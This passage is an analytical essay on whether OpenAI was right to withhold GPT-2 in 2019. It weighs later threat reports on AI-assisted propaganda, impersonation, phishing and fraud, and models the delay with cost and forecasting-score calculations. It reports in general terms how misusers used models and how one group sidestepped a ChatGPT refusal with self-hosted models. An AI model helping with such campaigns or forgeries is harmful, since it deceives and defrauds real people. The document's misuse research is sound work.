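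Propagandists often combine fake news and fake posts in this way, so the evidence on these two misuses overlaps. Anthropic and OpenAI rate how far such campaigns spread using the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure published by Brookings. Category 1 content stays on one platform, Category 2 content appears on several but shows little sign of reaching people beyond the campaign's own accounts, and Category 4 content reaches mainstream media. The table gives ratings from Anthropic's September 2026 report and two OpenAI reports from earlier that year, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*.

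| Campaign | What it produced | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from China-linked accounts about American data centres and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| LKM's websites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little engagement | 2 |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | View counts from the operators' own software | 2 |
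| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Articles and batches of comments | Usually fewer than ten reactions per Facebook post, but regional news sites ran some articles | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Articles under the name of an invented academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin" | African news sites ran them, but they made little impact on social media | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio and local news outlets | 4 |

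The categories describe how far content spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. A campaign can reach Category 4 by placing a few articles on regional websites, even if hardly anyone reads them. Audience figures can also mislead. The software behind the Malaysian campaign let its operators choose how many artificial views to give a target, and Anthropic saw a request for a million. OpenAI found a fake news account with 17,000 followers that was opened in 2014 under another name, used for three days, and then left silent until 2024, a pattern typical of hijacked accounts.

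OpenAI reported in February 2026 that AI-written text did not appear to decide whether a campaign succeeded. Some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and the posting account's popularity seemed to matter more. Anthropic found that campaigns reached the largest real audiences when state media carried their material. These findings support the earlier doubt about how much a campaign gains from cheaper text.

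The low engagement is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because Anthropic often sees campaigns while their operators are still preparing them. It banned some operators before they could build an audience, so their results do not show what they would have achieved if left alone.

Some later campaigns spread further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated them 4 and 5, the first campaigns it considered high-impact. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) reported that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real news outlets published under the names of fake journalists.

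The Russian campaign depended heavily on people. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that its operators set up a fake research centre and recruited staff in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The employees seem to have done much of the centre's published research themselves. ChatGPT helped the operators run the campaign and forge leaked documents, but the genuine research presumably did more to make the centre look respectable. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described another invented institute, which had copied academic work and created an index that flattered Russia, but appears to have reached relatively few people despite this preparation.

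By 2026, people were misusing language models for propaganda, sometimes on a large scale. None of these figures measures whether the material changed anyone's opinions, which would require comparing people who had seen it with similar people who had not. The Cornell team made such a comparison with GPT-2's stories in 2019 and found little effect on readers' views about policy.

### Impersonation

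GPT-2 was badly suited to impersonating a particular person, which takes accurate personal details and often a conversation. Weiss presented his comments as coming from social workers and worried parents, but he didn't need to convince anyone who knew the supposed writers. Someone posing as a real lawyer, by contrast, has to answer a client's questions consistently.

Later models could do this much better. In February 2026 OpenAI described a fraud, probably based in Cambodia, that targeted people who had already lost money to other frauds. The fraudsters used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers, some real and some invented, who offered to recover the money for a fee. They asked it for replies in American English or in a lawyer's style, and for a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. One of their websites imitated the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. Their messages suggested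 that they had taken thousands of dollars from individual victims. OpenAI could not verify those losses, but the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had publicly warned about the scheme.

The threat reports also describe other kinds of impersonation. Anthropic found an operation that had copied a real activist's account and used the copy to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers deceptive employment schemes that used fabricated résumés. OpenAI also banned accounts that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy offering paid work to American officials and policy analysts, but it could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails or replied to them.

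The fake lawyers used ChatGPT in large part to translate. GPT-2 translated poorly from French and was not trained to follow instructions, so its weights would have been of little use to them. Impersonation is therefore the clearest case of a misuse that better models made practical.

### Spam and phishing

In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues thought GPT-2 still needed too much supervision to reliably produce convincing template messages. They expected someone to eventually offer an easy public interface for generating text in bulk, which could enable misuse by unskilled people, but they could not predict when.

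OpenAI began offering its interface to GPT-3 in June 2020, and could see what customers were generating and stop them. In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and seven colleagues reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for dangers such as misleading political content, but it found a much wider range of misuse, some of it unanticipated and some more common than expected. The essay's two examples are spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies.

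OpenAI had spam on its list in 2019, so its mistake there was about how common that misuse would be. Racist roleplay fits the list less well, since someone can do it for private amusement without deceiving or harassing anybody.

OpenAI also changed its mind about the risk of long texts. It had limited how much text users could generate at once because past influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading pieces by hand. When it allowed longer texts in a pilot study, it found that the limits had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. Zelikman had made a similar argument in February 2019.

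This evidence is better than what OpenAI had in 2019 because it comes from real users, but it does not show that propaganda was rare. Brundage and his colleagues did not say how many of the hundreds fell into each category, and they could count only those OpenAI had caught. A careful propagandist also had reason to avoid a model that OpenAI was monitoring, especially when GPT-2 was free to download. Brundage and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI was looking into sharing incident statistics that year. The threat reports OpenAI began publishing in 2024 mainly describe selected cases, so they are poor evidence of how common each kind of misuse is.

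The later cases include much ordinary fraud. In June 2025 OpenAI described comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines, and a Cambodian "task scam", in which victims pay to unlock earnings that don't exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, describes misusers who mostly added AI to their existing methods to save time and avoid errors. OpenAI also found that a group of accounts linked to phishing worked faster and adapted better to local languages, but gained no new ways to attack.

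By 2026 some attackers had automated much more of the work. Anthropic found a group, which it linked to Russian espionage, that used Claude to choose and register web addresses, set up servers, send phishing emails and check which victims had fallen for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and used one of its phishing platforms to steal email from at least eight. The stolen email is much firmer evidence of harm than a count of views. But the group mostly needed software and web infrastructure, which GPT-2 could not have provided.

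Financial losses are harder to trace. OpenAI thought that one romance scam network in Cambodia was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' records suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The scammers found victims through paid advertisements, and part of the operation used an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist.

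Romance scams are much older than AI, and these scammers would probably have defrauded some of the same people without ChatGPT. Even an exact figure for the losses would therefore not measure the model's effect. That would require knowing how many more victims each worker could handle with ChatGPT, or how many more people replied.

### What finding nothing can show

In November 2019, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2. How informative that is depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Suppose you initially thought there was a 30% chance that someone had run a serious campaign with GPT-2. By the calculation used earlier for amateurs and intelligence agencies, finding nothing lowers that to 23% if your monitoring catches 30% of such campaigns, and to 4% if it catches 90%. Someone who expected misuse could therefore reasonably keep expecting it after months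 of finding nothing, unless the monitoring was good.

Misuse of GPT-2 probably had a low chance of being detected, because someone had to notice a campaign that used it, realise that a program wrote the text, trace the text to GPT-2 and make the finding public. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, all four would succeed only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

In the week before OpenAI said it had seen no misuse, Weiss put a thousand GPT-2 comments on a government website. It was a demonstration, and he reported it himself, so it does not show that OpenAI's statement was wrong. But a malicious campaign could have submitted the same comments without telling anyone, and readers would have had little chance of recognising them as machine-written.

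Finding no misuse is stronger evidence against widespread misuse than against a single campaign. With 20 independent campaigns, each with a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that all stayed hidden would be about 12% (0.9²⁰). Some harms would also be obvious to users even if they could not identify the model behind them, such as a flood of fake posts that made a large forum unusable.

Monitoring a hosted model only partly solves the problem, because misusers can switch to other models. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese programme for silencing critics that seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that used AI models running on its own computers. The developers of those models cannot see how they are used there, just as OpenAI cannot see how people use downloaded copies of GPT-2. OpenAI learned of the programme because someone linked to Chinese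 law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports. ChatGPT had earlier refused to help this person plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the reports suggested that the programme had gone ahead with it.

The threat reports can also make misuse look worse than it usually is. Anthropic said it had chosen its most notable and novel cases, which were not typical. These cases are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not of how often they happen.

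### Never, later or prevented?

People who say the harm from GPT-2 "did not materialise" could mean that it never came, that it came later with better models, or that the delay helped prevent it. Some evidence supports each explanation, and different ones may be true of different misuses.

The argument that serious harm never came is strongest for propaganda meant to change opinions. OpenAI's monitoring in 2019 found no such propaganda, although it would probably have missed a skilled group. The later campaigns are better evidence, because their operators had much better models and still often failed to find an audience. If stronger models had little effect on public opinion, GPT-2 probably had even less. The argument does not extend to fraud, which can do harm by deceiving only a few people.

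The evidence that harm came later is strongest for impersonation and phishing. Solaiman and colleagues had expected easy interfaces to help unskilled misusers, and OpenAI's records from GPT-3 and ChatGPT include many people who needed no knowledge of machine learning. But misuse did not always require a better model. Weiss was able to flood a consultation in 2019 with the smallest GPT-2, so others who did not do the same probably lacked the motive or the idea, or saw little to gain. Later models also helped misusers with tasks outside OpenAI's four examples, such as writing malicious software and managing staff.

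The claim that the delay prevented harm is the hardest to support, because it requires knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. Online talk of misusing GPT-2 had declined by the time OpenAI released a second version in May, so some people may have lost interest before they could get a larger model. But the people OpenAI observed seemed unable to carry out their ideas, so a larger model might not have helped them much.

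If the delay had been preventing a lot of misuse, misuse would probably have risen once the delay ended, unless people had used the time to build defences. OpenAI reported no significant misuse in the eleven weeks after Brown students publicly released OpenGPT-2, their full-sized copy, though the period was short and OpenAI's monitoring was limited. The defences were also weak. In November OpenAI's best detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and the Medicaid website had accepted all of Weiss's comments.

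Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the delay would also give the public time to grow a little more sceptical of what they read. Weiss's survey, conducted more than eight months after the announcement, is a small test of this. His participants knew that some of the comments came from a bot, but they still attributed more than two-thirds of the bot's comments to people.

Salesforce's CTRL is a rough comparison. The company published the full model in September 2019 without a staged release, and users could steer it more easily than GPT-2. In November, Solaiman and colleagues reported no significant move towards misuse of language models in general. This suggests that releasing CTRL all at once did not quickly lead to visible misuse, but CTRL was much less famous than GPT-2 and had been public for only about two months.

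## Was withholding the model a mistake?

The delay now seems unnecessary to many people, because nobody has shown that anyone did serious harm with GPT-2 after OpenAI published it in full. People who have examined the decision more closely disagree about what OpenAI got wrong, and even about why it waited. Two of them, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, helped make the decision and have since left the company.

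The earliest verdicts were more about the experiment than the danger, and they used standards the release could meet even if GPT-2 was harmless. A researcher at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and new technology, called the debate about publication norms, which OpenAI had started by withholding GPT-2, the most attention-grabbing AI governance discussion of 2019. Shevlane called the staged release a "partial success" because it kept similar models from the public for some months and several other groups followed OpenAI's lead.

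### Right about the direction, wrong about the timing

Clark was more critical in *Import AI 375*, a June 2024 issue of his newsletter. He wrote that all four misuses on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. OpenAI had also failed to anticipate that people would fill the internet with low-grade text to make money, which he considered probably the most disruptive use of language models. This use did not fit a list of malicious uses because the people doing it need not intend harm.

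Clark thought OpenAI had misjudged the timing partly because its staff imagined what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few organisations have that much skill and money, even among intelligence agencies. Misuse became widespread only after the arrival of tools that anyone could operate, such as ChatGPT. The staff also saw GPT-2 as the first of a series. They had begun research on what became known as scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Their fear may have been reasonable about later models even if it was premature about GPT-2.

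Clark drew several lessons from this. One was that strong claims need strong evidence. OpenAI had warned about impersonation without running an experiment on it, whereas the study of how readers judged synthetic news gave people firmer evidence to discuss. Another was to expect a backlash. Clark suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong.

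Shevlane's interviews partly support him. Rowan Zellers's team asked for access, but OpenAI offered only a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model, without the weights or any control over sampling. The team could not do its research with that, so it built Grover. The Brown students who made OpenGPT-2 had also first wanted to study the original. But the number of copies is a poor measure of the risk of misuse. If OpenAI had published everything in February, few people would have needed a copy because they could have downloaded the original. The backlash may have shortened the delay, but immediate release would still have made the full model available sooner.

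Clark also argued that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls so fast. By his deliberately high estimates, training a model like GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later. This is a good objection to withholding a model for years, but a much weaker one to withholding it for nine months. At the rate Andrej Karpathy's figures imply, the cost would only have halved in that time.

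He concluded more broadly that people working on AI policy should push for a few measures that would be good in almost any future, rather than measures designed for one future they feel sure about. He had become wary of licences for AI developers, worldwide pauses and new regulatory agencies, because governments rarely give up a power once they have it. He still supported the GPT-2 announcement's proposal that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He also accepted that strong regulation might become necessary if models kept improving as he expected.

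GPT-2 is a good example of correctly listing dangers but getting their timing wrong. It is weak evidence about whether governments hold on to power, because a private company imposed this restriction on itself and lifted it after nine months.

### OpenAI and Brundage disagree

OpenAI gave its own verdict in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single moment, when AI would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer who believes this can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and preferred "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases a system, learns from how people use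 it and applies the lessons to the next one.

Brundage objected within days in posts that TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, and that none of it depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He asked what evidence there was that the caution had been "disproportionate" given what people knew at the time. He accepted that, in hindsight, immediate release would probably have been fine.

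The word "disproportionate" probably comes from OpenAI itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage with that word in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), but OpenAI's page now has "outsized".

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. Nolan reported that he praised most of the document but feared it would encourage OpenAI to dismiss concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Nolan thought OpenAI was arguing that its fears of misuse had proved overblown. That goes further than what OpenAI wrote, because OpenAI compared the caution with GPT-2's apparent power and did not discuss what people later did with the model.

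### The dispute and the documents of 2019

The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account of OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI did not mention AGI in the February announcement. It gave misuse as its reason and wrote that it expected such concerns to "grow over time", which fits a gradual increase in risk better than a sudden leap.

Brundage's remarks from that day are stronger evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he criticised separating short-term from long-term concerns about AI. He attributed this separation to overconfident views that AI would not be a big deal until it suddenly became a huge one, and he saw growing evidence that "we're in a more sort of gradual world". He said this six years before he had any reason to defend himself on the subject. However, his remarks show only what he believed, and the announcement had seven authors.

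Other employees' comments to Shevlane give OpenAI's version some support. Cameron, the senior employee, wanted to change publication norms well before new ones became essential, which is a form of practice. He also described "discontinuous jumps in capability" as moments when the future suddenly arrives, but he meant several jumps, not a single leap to AGI. Practice also makes sense if progress is gradual, since a developer that expects each model to be somewhat more dangerous than the last has good reason to rehearse early.

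Brundage's "100% consistent" is still an exaggeration. In February OpenAI did not promise to publish the larger models, and Shevlane notes that the company's policy at first looked like partial release. OpenAI adopted staged release only in May. From then on, its approach closely resembled iterative deployment. The one large difference is that OpenAI can alter or withdraw a product it hosts, but it could not withdraw any version of GPT-2 it had published.

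OpenAI also kept more of its 2019 approach than the contrast between two world views suggests. In the 2025 document, it said it might limit riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings, and that anyone publishing weights should consider how malicious people could modify them.

Mowshowitz defended the delay on different grounds from Brundage. He considered GPT-2 a "phase change", a shift large enough that existing precautions might no longer fit, and nobody knew what would happen if OpenAI published it. In his view "nothing" happened, but the concerns look silly only in hindsight. He argued that people who wait for visible effects before responding to exponential progress will respond too late. Brundage and Mowshowitz both defended the delay despite disagreeing about whether progress was gradual, which suggests that the case for waiting does not depend on whether it was.

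Mowshowitz was less accurate when he wrote that OpenAI had tested GPT-2 while it could still turn the model off, since OpenAI could only hold back the next version. He himself distinguishes between open and closed iterative deployment, and thinks a developer can move much faster with closed models because it has better options if something goes wrong.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often, with minor changes each time. The GPT-2 series came fairly close to this, since each model had two to three times as many parameters as the one before. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2, so OpenAI's observations of GPT-2 were a less reliable guide to the new model.

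### Did the caution do lasting harm?

The day after the announcement, AI researcher Anima Anandkumar called OpenAI's conduct the "opposite of open" in a tweet to Clark that Packt Hub reproduced. She accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility and science. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought OpenAI had benefited in three ways: it had done good work, it had inflated the work's importance by preventing replication, and it could talk about saving the world.

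Both were reacting to the announcement, so they could not know whether any damage would last. Later events fit part of Anandkumar's complaint. According to Shevlane, Google, Microsoft and Facebook quietly held back models because of possible risks. In early 2020, for example, Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and Microsoft a language model with 17 billion. Cameron thought OpenAI had made "a loud enough noise" about the dangers of such models to change other companies' incentives. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025.

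GPT-2 was only one cause of this change. OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020, and a company that sells access has a commercial reason not to give the weights away. People who think weights should sometimes stay private will also see part of the change as a benefit.

The damage to credibility is easier to see but harder to measure. People still bring up GPT-2 in online discussions as an example of AI companies exaggerating their products' dangers. If a false alarm makes the public less likely to believe a later, accurate warning, the harm could exceed anything researchers lost in 2019. But people mostly remember the phrase "too dangerous to release", which came from headlines. OpenAI could have delayed the model with less publicity, so the announcement caused more of this damage than the delay did.

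### A good decision or a good outcome?

We have to judge the decision to withhold GPT-2 by what OpenAI knew, or could have found out, in February 2019. Insuring a house is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. In the same way, if GPT-2 had a 10% chance of causing serious harm, a delay would look needless afterwards nine times out of ten, however sensible it was.

Hindsight bias makes this question hard to answer. Once people learn how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was and to misremember what they expected. In 2019 GPT-2's abilities surprised even its makers, though a reader who has used ChatGPT may find it hard to imagine being alarmed by the model.

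People who took part can also misremember the release. Clark recalled in 2024 that OpenAI had made "very confident claims" and had seen the harms as imminent. In the announcement, however, OpenAI said it was unsure of its decision and gave no dates for the harms. Clark may have been remembering conversations inside the company, or he may have remembered the forecast as bolder than it was. Journalists' accounts contain errors too. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* describes OpenAI as releasing a partial version after six months, but the smallest model came out on the first day.

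Hindsight bias cannot explain all the criticism, because some critics wrote before the outcome was known. In February 2019, Hugh Zhang argued that the samples were too poor to misuse directly, and Zachary Lipton argued that other laboratories would soon catch up. Uncertainty is not a complete defence for OpenAI either, because a good decision includes a reasonable effort to gather easily obtained evidence first. The Cornell team's first survey needed only about 125 readers per story, and OpenAI could have run something similar before the announcement. Cameron told Shevlane that in April 2019, two months after the announcement, a colleague "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions.

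### The options in February 2019

OpenAI had at least five options, some of which it could combine.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Researchers can study and use the full model immediately | OpenAI cannot reverse it if the model proves harmful |
| Publish in stages | OpenAI can watch how people use weaker versions first | Honest users wait, and weaker versions may be a poor guide |
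| Share with selected partners | Outsiders can test the full model before the public has it | Few people can take part, and someone might leak the weights |
| Host the model and offer access | OpenAI can see misuse and cut people off | It takes staff and servers, and makes the model easier for unskilled people to use |
| Say nothing | No publicity to attract people who want to copy the model | Nobody outside can prepare or object |

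Hosted access looks attractive in retrospect because OpenAI adopted it for GPT-3. Robin, the policy employee, described it to Shevlane as "unfinished business from GPT-2". But GPT-3 took more than a hundred times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, so few people could build their own. Anyone OpenAI banned from a hosted GPT-2 could have downloaded OpenGPT-2 from August. Until then, hosting would still have shown OpenAI how ordinary people used the full model, which it never learned from watching forums. Hosting would have needed close monitoring, given Clark's view that simple interfaces were what allowed misuse to spread.

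OpenAI could have stayed silent by hiding GPT-2 altogether, or by publishing the paper with neither the weights nor a warning. Either would probably have drawn fewer copiers. But Google researchers had already written publicly about generating long, realistic articles, so hiding GPT-2 would not have kept the idea secret for long. Silence would also have prevented the debate OpenAI wanted. Cameron said the company had expected a bad reception: "we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out."

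OpenAI could most easily have improved its staged release by giving partners access earlier. It began to form partnerships only in May, three months into the nine-month release. If it had signed up a few teams before announcing GPT-2 in February, they could have started measuring how credible the model's text was and how well it could be detected while people were still arguing about hand-picked samples. This could also have answered Matt Gardner's complaint that journalists had tried the model before scientists.

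Shevlane points out that GPT-2 was in one respect an unusually good candidate for staged release, because text that coherent was only just becoming possible. But Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, thought it was too easy to copy, which made it a poor candidate in that respect.

### When does a delay pay?

A delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

p × f × H > C

Here p is the chance of serious misuse if the developer publishes at once, f is the share of that risk the delay removes, H is the harm from that misuse, and C is the loss caused by the delay. This is the earlier inequality with p × f in place of p₁ − p₀, which separates how dangerous the model is from how much the delay helps.

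Suppose serious misuse would do 100 times as much harm as the delay, so that H = 100 and C = 1. If the delay removes a fifth of the risk (f = 0.2), it is worthwhile when p is above 1 / (0.2 × 100), or 5%. If it removes only a twentieth (f = 0.05), p must exceed 20%. Two people who agree that the chance of misuse is 10% can therefore disagree about whether to wait if they disagree about f.

The developer may also learn something by waiting. If that is worth V, the delay pays when

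p > (C − V) / (f × H)

The table shows the minimum p for various values of f, first if waiting teaches nothing and then if the lessons make up for half the loss from the delay.

| Share of the risk removed (f) | Threshold for p if V = 0 | Threshold for p if V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% |

For GPT-2, f was probably small. The delay kept an equivalent model from the general public for about six months. Suppose GPT-2 would have been useful to misusers for three years before better models replaced it, and that 60% of the risk came from people who could not train a copy themselves. Then the delay prevented 60% of the risk for a sixth of that time, so f was about 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. It would be lower if misusers needed some months to learn how to use the model, and higher if people used the delay to build good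 defences.

V is harder to estimate. Shevlane sees staged release as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn how a technology affects society only after it has spread too widely to reverse. A Berkeley doctoral student similarly told him that publishing a model clarifies whether people can misuse it, "and at that point, it's too late".

Waiting helps with this only if what the developer learns could change its decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance that tests reveal a good reason not to publish, and that heeding it would avoid a loss of 10. Then V is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the developer would publish regardless, this part of V is zero. Mowshowitz similarly thinks iterative deployment can work well only if the developer uses it partly to decide when to stop. OpenAI never said what finding would have made it stop.

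Waiting can still be valuable as practice, or because the lessons help with later models. But a developer also learns from releasing a model, so V should include only what waiting adds. If early release would have taught OpenAI more than waiting did, V is negative, which is roughly what the company's 2025 view of deployment implies.

### Which term does each side dispute?

Most of the disagreements about GPT-2 concern different parts of this calculation.

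| Who | Disputed term | Their view |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | p and H | The text is too poor to misuse directly, and people will learn to distrust fakes |
| Brundage | p | Nobody could be confident in February 2019 that the risk was low |
| Lipton | f | Other laboratories will soon have similar models |
| Zellers | f | Researchers need strong generators to build defences |
| Anandkumar | C | Secrecy holds back academics and makes results harder to reproduce |
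| Clark in 2024 | p, f and H | Misuse came later and mattered less than expected, and withholding encouraged copies |
| Buck Shlegeris | V | This model would do little direct harm, but researchers need practice in respecting caution |
| OpenAI in 2025 | V | Developers learn how to make the next system safe by deploying the current one |

The dates when copies of GPT-2 appeared show roughly how long the delay lasted, and therefore roughly what f was. The absence of known harm lowers reasonable estimates of p, though only in retrospect. Nobody has measured C, which includes any damage to the credibility of later warnings, so the 100 to 1 ratio of H to C is still a guess.

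With f at 0.1 and V at 0.5, delaying release was worthwhile if the chance of serious misuse was above 5%. Given what OpenAI had seen by February 2019, it was reasonable to believe the chance was that high, though also reasonable to disagree for anyone who found the samples as unconvincing as Zhang did. Waiting about six months was therefore not clearly a mistake. OpenAI more clearly erred in how it used the time, because it began the delay without partners, experiments on readers or a stated condition for release.

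The final eleven weeks of withholding are harder to justify, because OpenGPT-2 had brought f close to zero. Withholding also hindered researchers less by then, since they could use OpenGPT-2 instead. The remaining reason to wait was to finish the experiment, which was the reason OpenAI gave for continuing.

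## What can one episode show about how well developers judge danger?

A developer can be right about a danger by luck or wrong despite good judgement, so we would normally assess its skill from a long record of judgements, as we would for a doctor or a weather forecaster. With GPT-2 we have only one publicly stated fear and one outcome, which nobody observed very well.

### How to score a forecast

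A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. In their research review *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) point out that one false statement does not discredit a 70% forecast. But if she gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with her judgement.

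The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. If o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a forecast of p scores

(p − o)²

and lower is better. Someone who gave serious harm from GPT-2 a 10% chance would score 0.01 if no harm came and 0.81 if it did. For someone who said 60%, the scores would be 0.36 and 0.16. To judge a forecaster we average her scores over many events.

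Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. If she really believes the chance is q but states p, she should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. She can't improve her expected score by exaggerating a danger or playing it down.

Good calibration is not enough to decide which models to withhold. Suppose one of twenty models is dangerous. A developer that gives every model a 5% chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which one is, and its average Brier score is 0.0475. Another developer gives 50% to two models, one of which is the dangerous one, and 0% to the other eighteen. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets a better score of 0.025. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into separate terms for calibration and for this ability to tell cases apart, which he called resolution.

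We can't apply the formula to GPT-2, because OpenAI stated no probability and did not define serious harm. Its fear was also conditional, since it was about what people would do if OpenAI published the full model in February. The November release differed somewhat from the one it feared, because by then people had had months of warning and could already download similar models.

### How much one harmless outcome tells us

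We can still ask what the outcome would tell us about people who had stated probabilities. Imagine two judges in February 2019, one of whom gave serious harm a 10% chance and the other 60%. If no harm follows, the first judge had considered that outcome 90% likely and the second only 40%. The ratio between them,

0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25

measures how strongly the outcome favours the first judge. If you had trusted both equally beforehand, you should now be 69% confident that the first had the better estimate. This is weak evidence for such a large disagreement. When a coin lands heads once, that favours the theory that it has two heads over the theory that it is fair by 2 to 1, which is nearly as much.

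Serious harm would have been more informative. It would have favoured the second judge by 6 to 1 (0.6 / 0.1).

Even a ratio of 2.25 is too high for GPT-2, because serious misuse could have gone unnoticed. Suppose people would have noticed and reported serious misuse 30% of the time. The first judge should then put the probability of hearing no reports of it at 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97, and the second at 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82. The ratio falls to 1.18, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence about which of them was right.

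The delay weakens the evidence less than poor monitoring does, unless the delay was much more effective than it seems to have been. If it removed a tenth of the risk, as in the earlier rough estimate, the ratio falls only from 2.25 to 1.98. If it removed half, the ratio would fall to 1.36.

Most real disagreements are also narrower than 10% against 60%. If the judges' estimates are a and b, with a the lower, the number of independent harmless cases that would favour the calmer judge by 20 to 1 is

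n = ln 20 / ln((1 − a) / (1 − b))

rounded up to a whole number.

| The judges' estimates | Ratio after one harmless case | Harmless cases to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 2.25 | 4 |
| 10% and 30% | 1.29 | 12 |
| 5% and 10% | 1.06 | 56 |
| 1% and 5% | 1.04 | 73 |
| 1% and 2% | 1.01 | 296 |

The difference between 5% and 10% mattered for GPT-2 because the earlier calculation put the threshold for a worthwhile delay somewhere in that range. One harmless release gives little evidence about whether an estimate at the low or high end of the range was more accurate.

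56 cases would rarely be enough. If the 5% judge is right, about one case in twenty will be harmful, and the chance that 56 in a row are harmless is only about 6%. Each harmful case favours the 10% judge by 2 to 1, which cancels the evidence from about 13 harmless ones. Reaching 20 to 1 would therefore take roughly 180 cases on average.

The cases must also be independent, so the four versions of GPT-2 don't count as four separate cases. They produced the same kind of text, and the same people could have misused them. If spammers ignored the 355-million-parameter version because they had cheaper methods, they probably ignored the next one for the same reason.

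### Six judgements instead of one

We can learn more from GPT-2 by splitting the judgement into parts. Suppose two people both put the chance of serious misuse at 9%, but for different reasons. One thinks it 90% likely that the text can pass for human writing, 50% likely that someone will then try to use it for serious harm, and 20% likely that the attempt will succeed. The other's estimates are 30%, 60% and 50%. Both sets multiply to 9%, so we cannot tell from the absence of harm who understood the model better. But suppose a survey finds that readers fail to recognise the text as machine-written. If we take this as settling whether the text can pass for human writing, it favours the first person by 3 to 1 (0.9 / 0.3). That is stronger evidence than the outcome gave us about two judges who disagreed enormously.

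The table divides OpenAI's view of GPT-2 in a similar way. OpenAI left much of that view unstated, so some entries are reconstructions of what it seems to have believed.

| Part | OpenAI's view in February 2019 | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Readers might take GPT-2's text for a person's | Readers found its news stories fairly credible and could not recognise its short comments | Right |
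| Likely actors | People with little skill were a fairly immediate threat | Some discussed misuse, but OpenAI saw none of them carry it out | Wrong about GPT-2 |
| Timing | No dates, but harm might come soon enough to justify withholding the model | The well-documented harm came later, mostly with much stronger models | Too early |
| Speed of replication | Some groups could copy the model, but withholding it would limit how many did so at first | Several groups built equivalents within months, and the public could download one after six | Roughly right, but vague |
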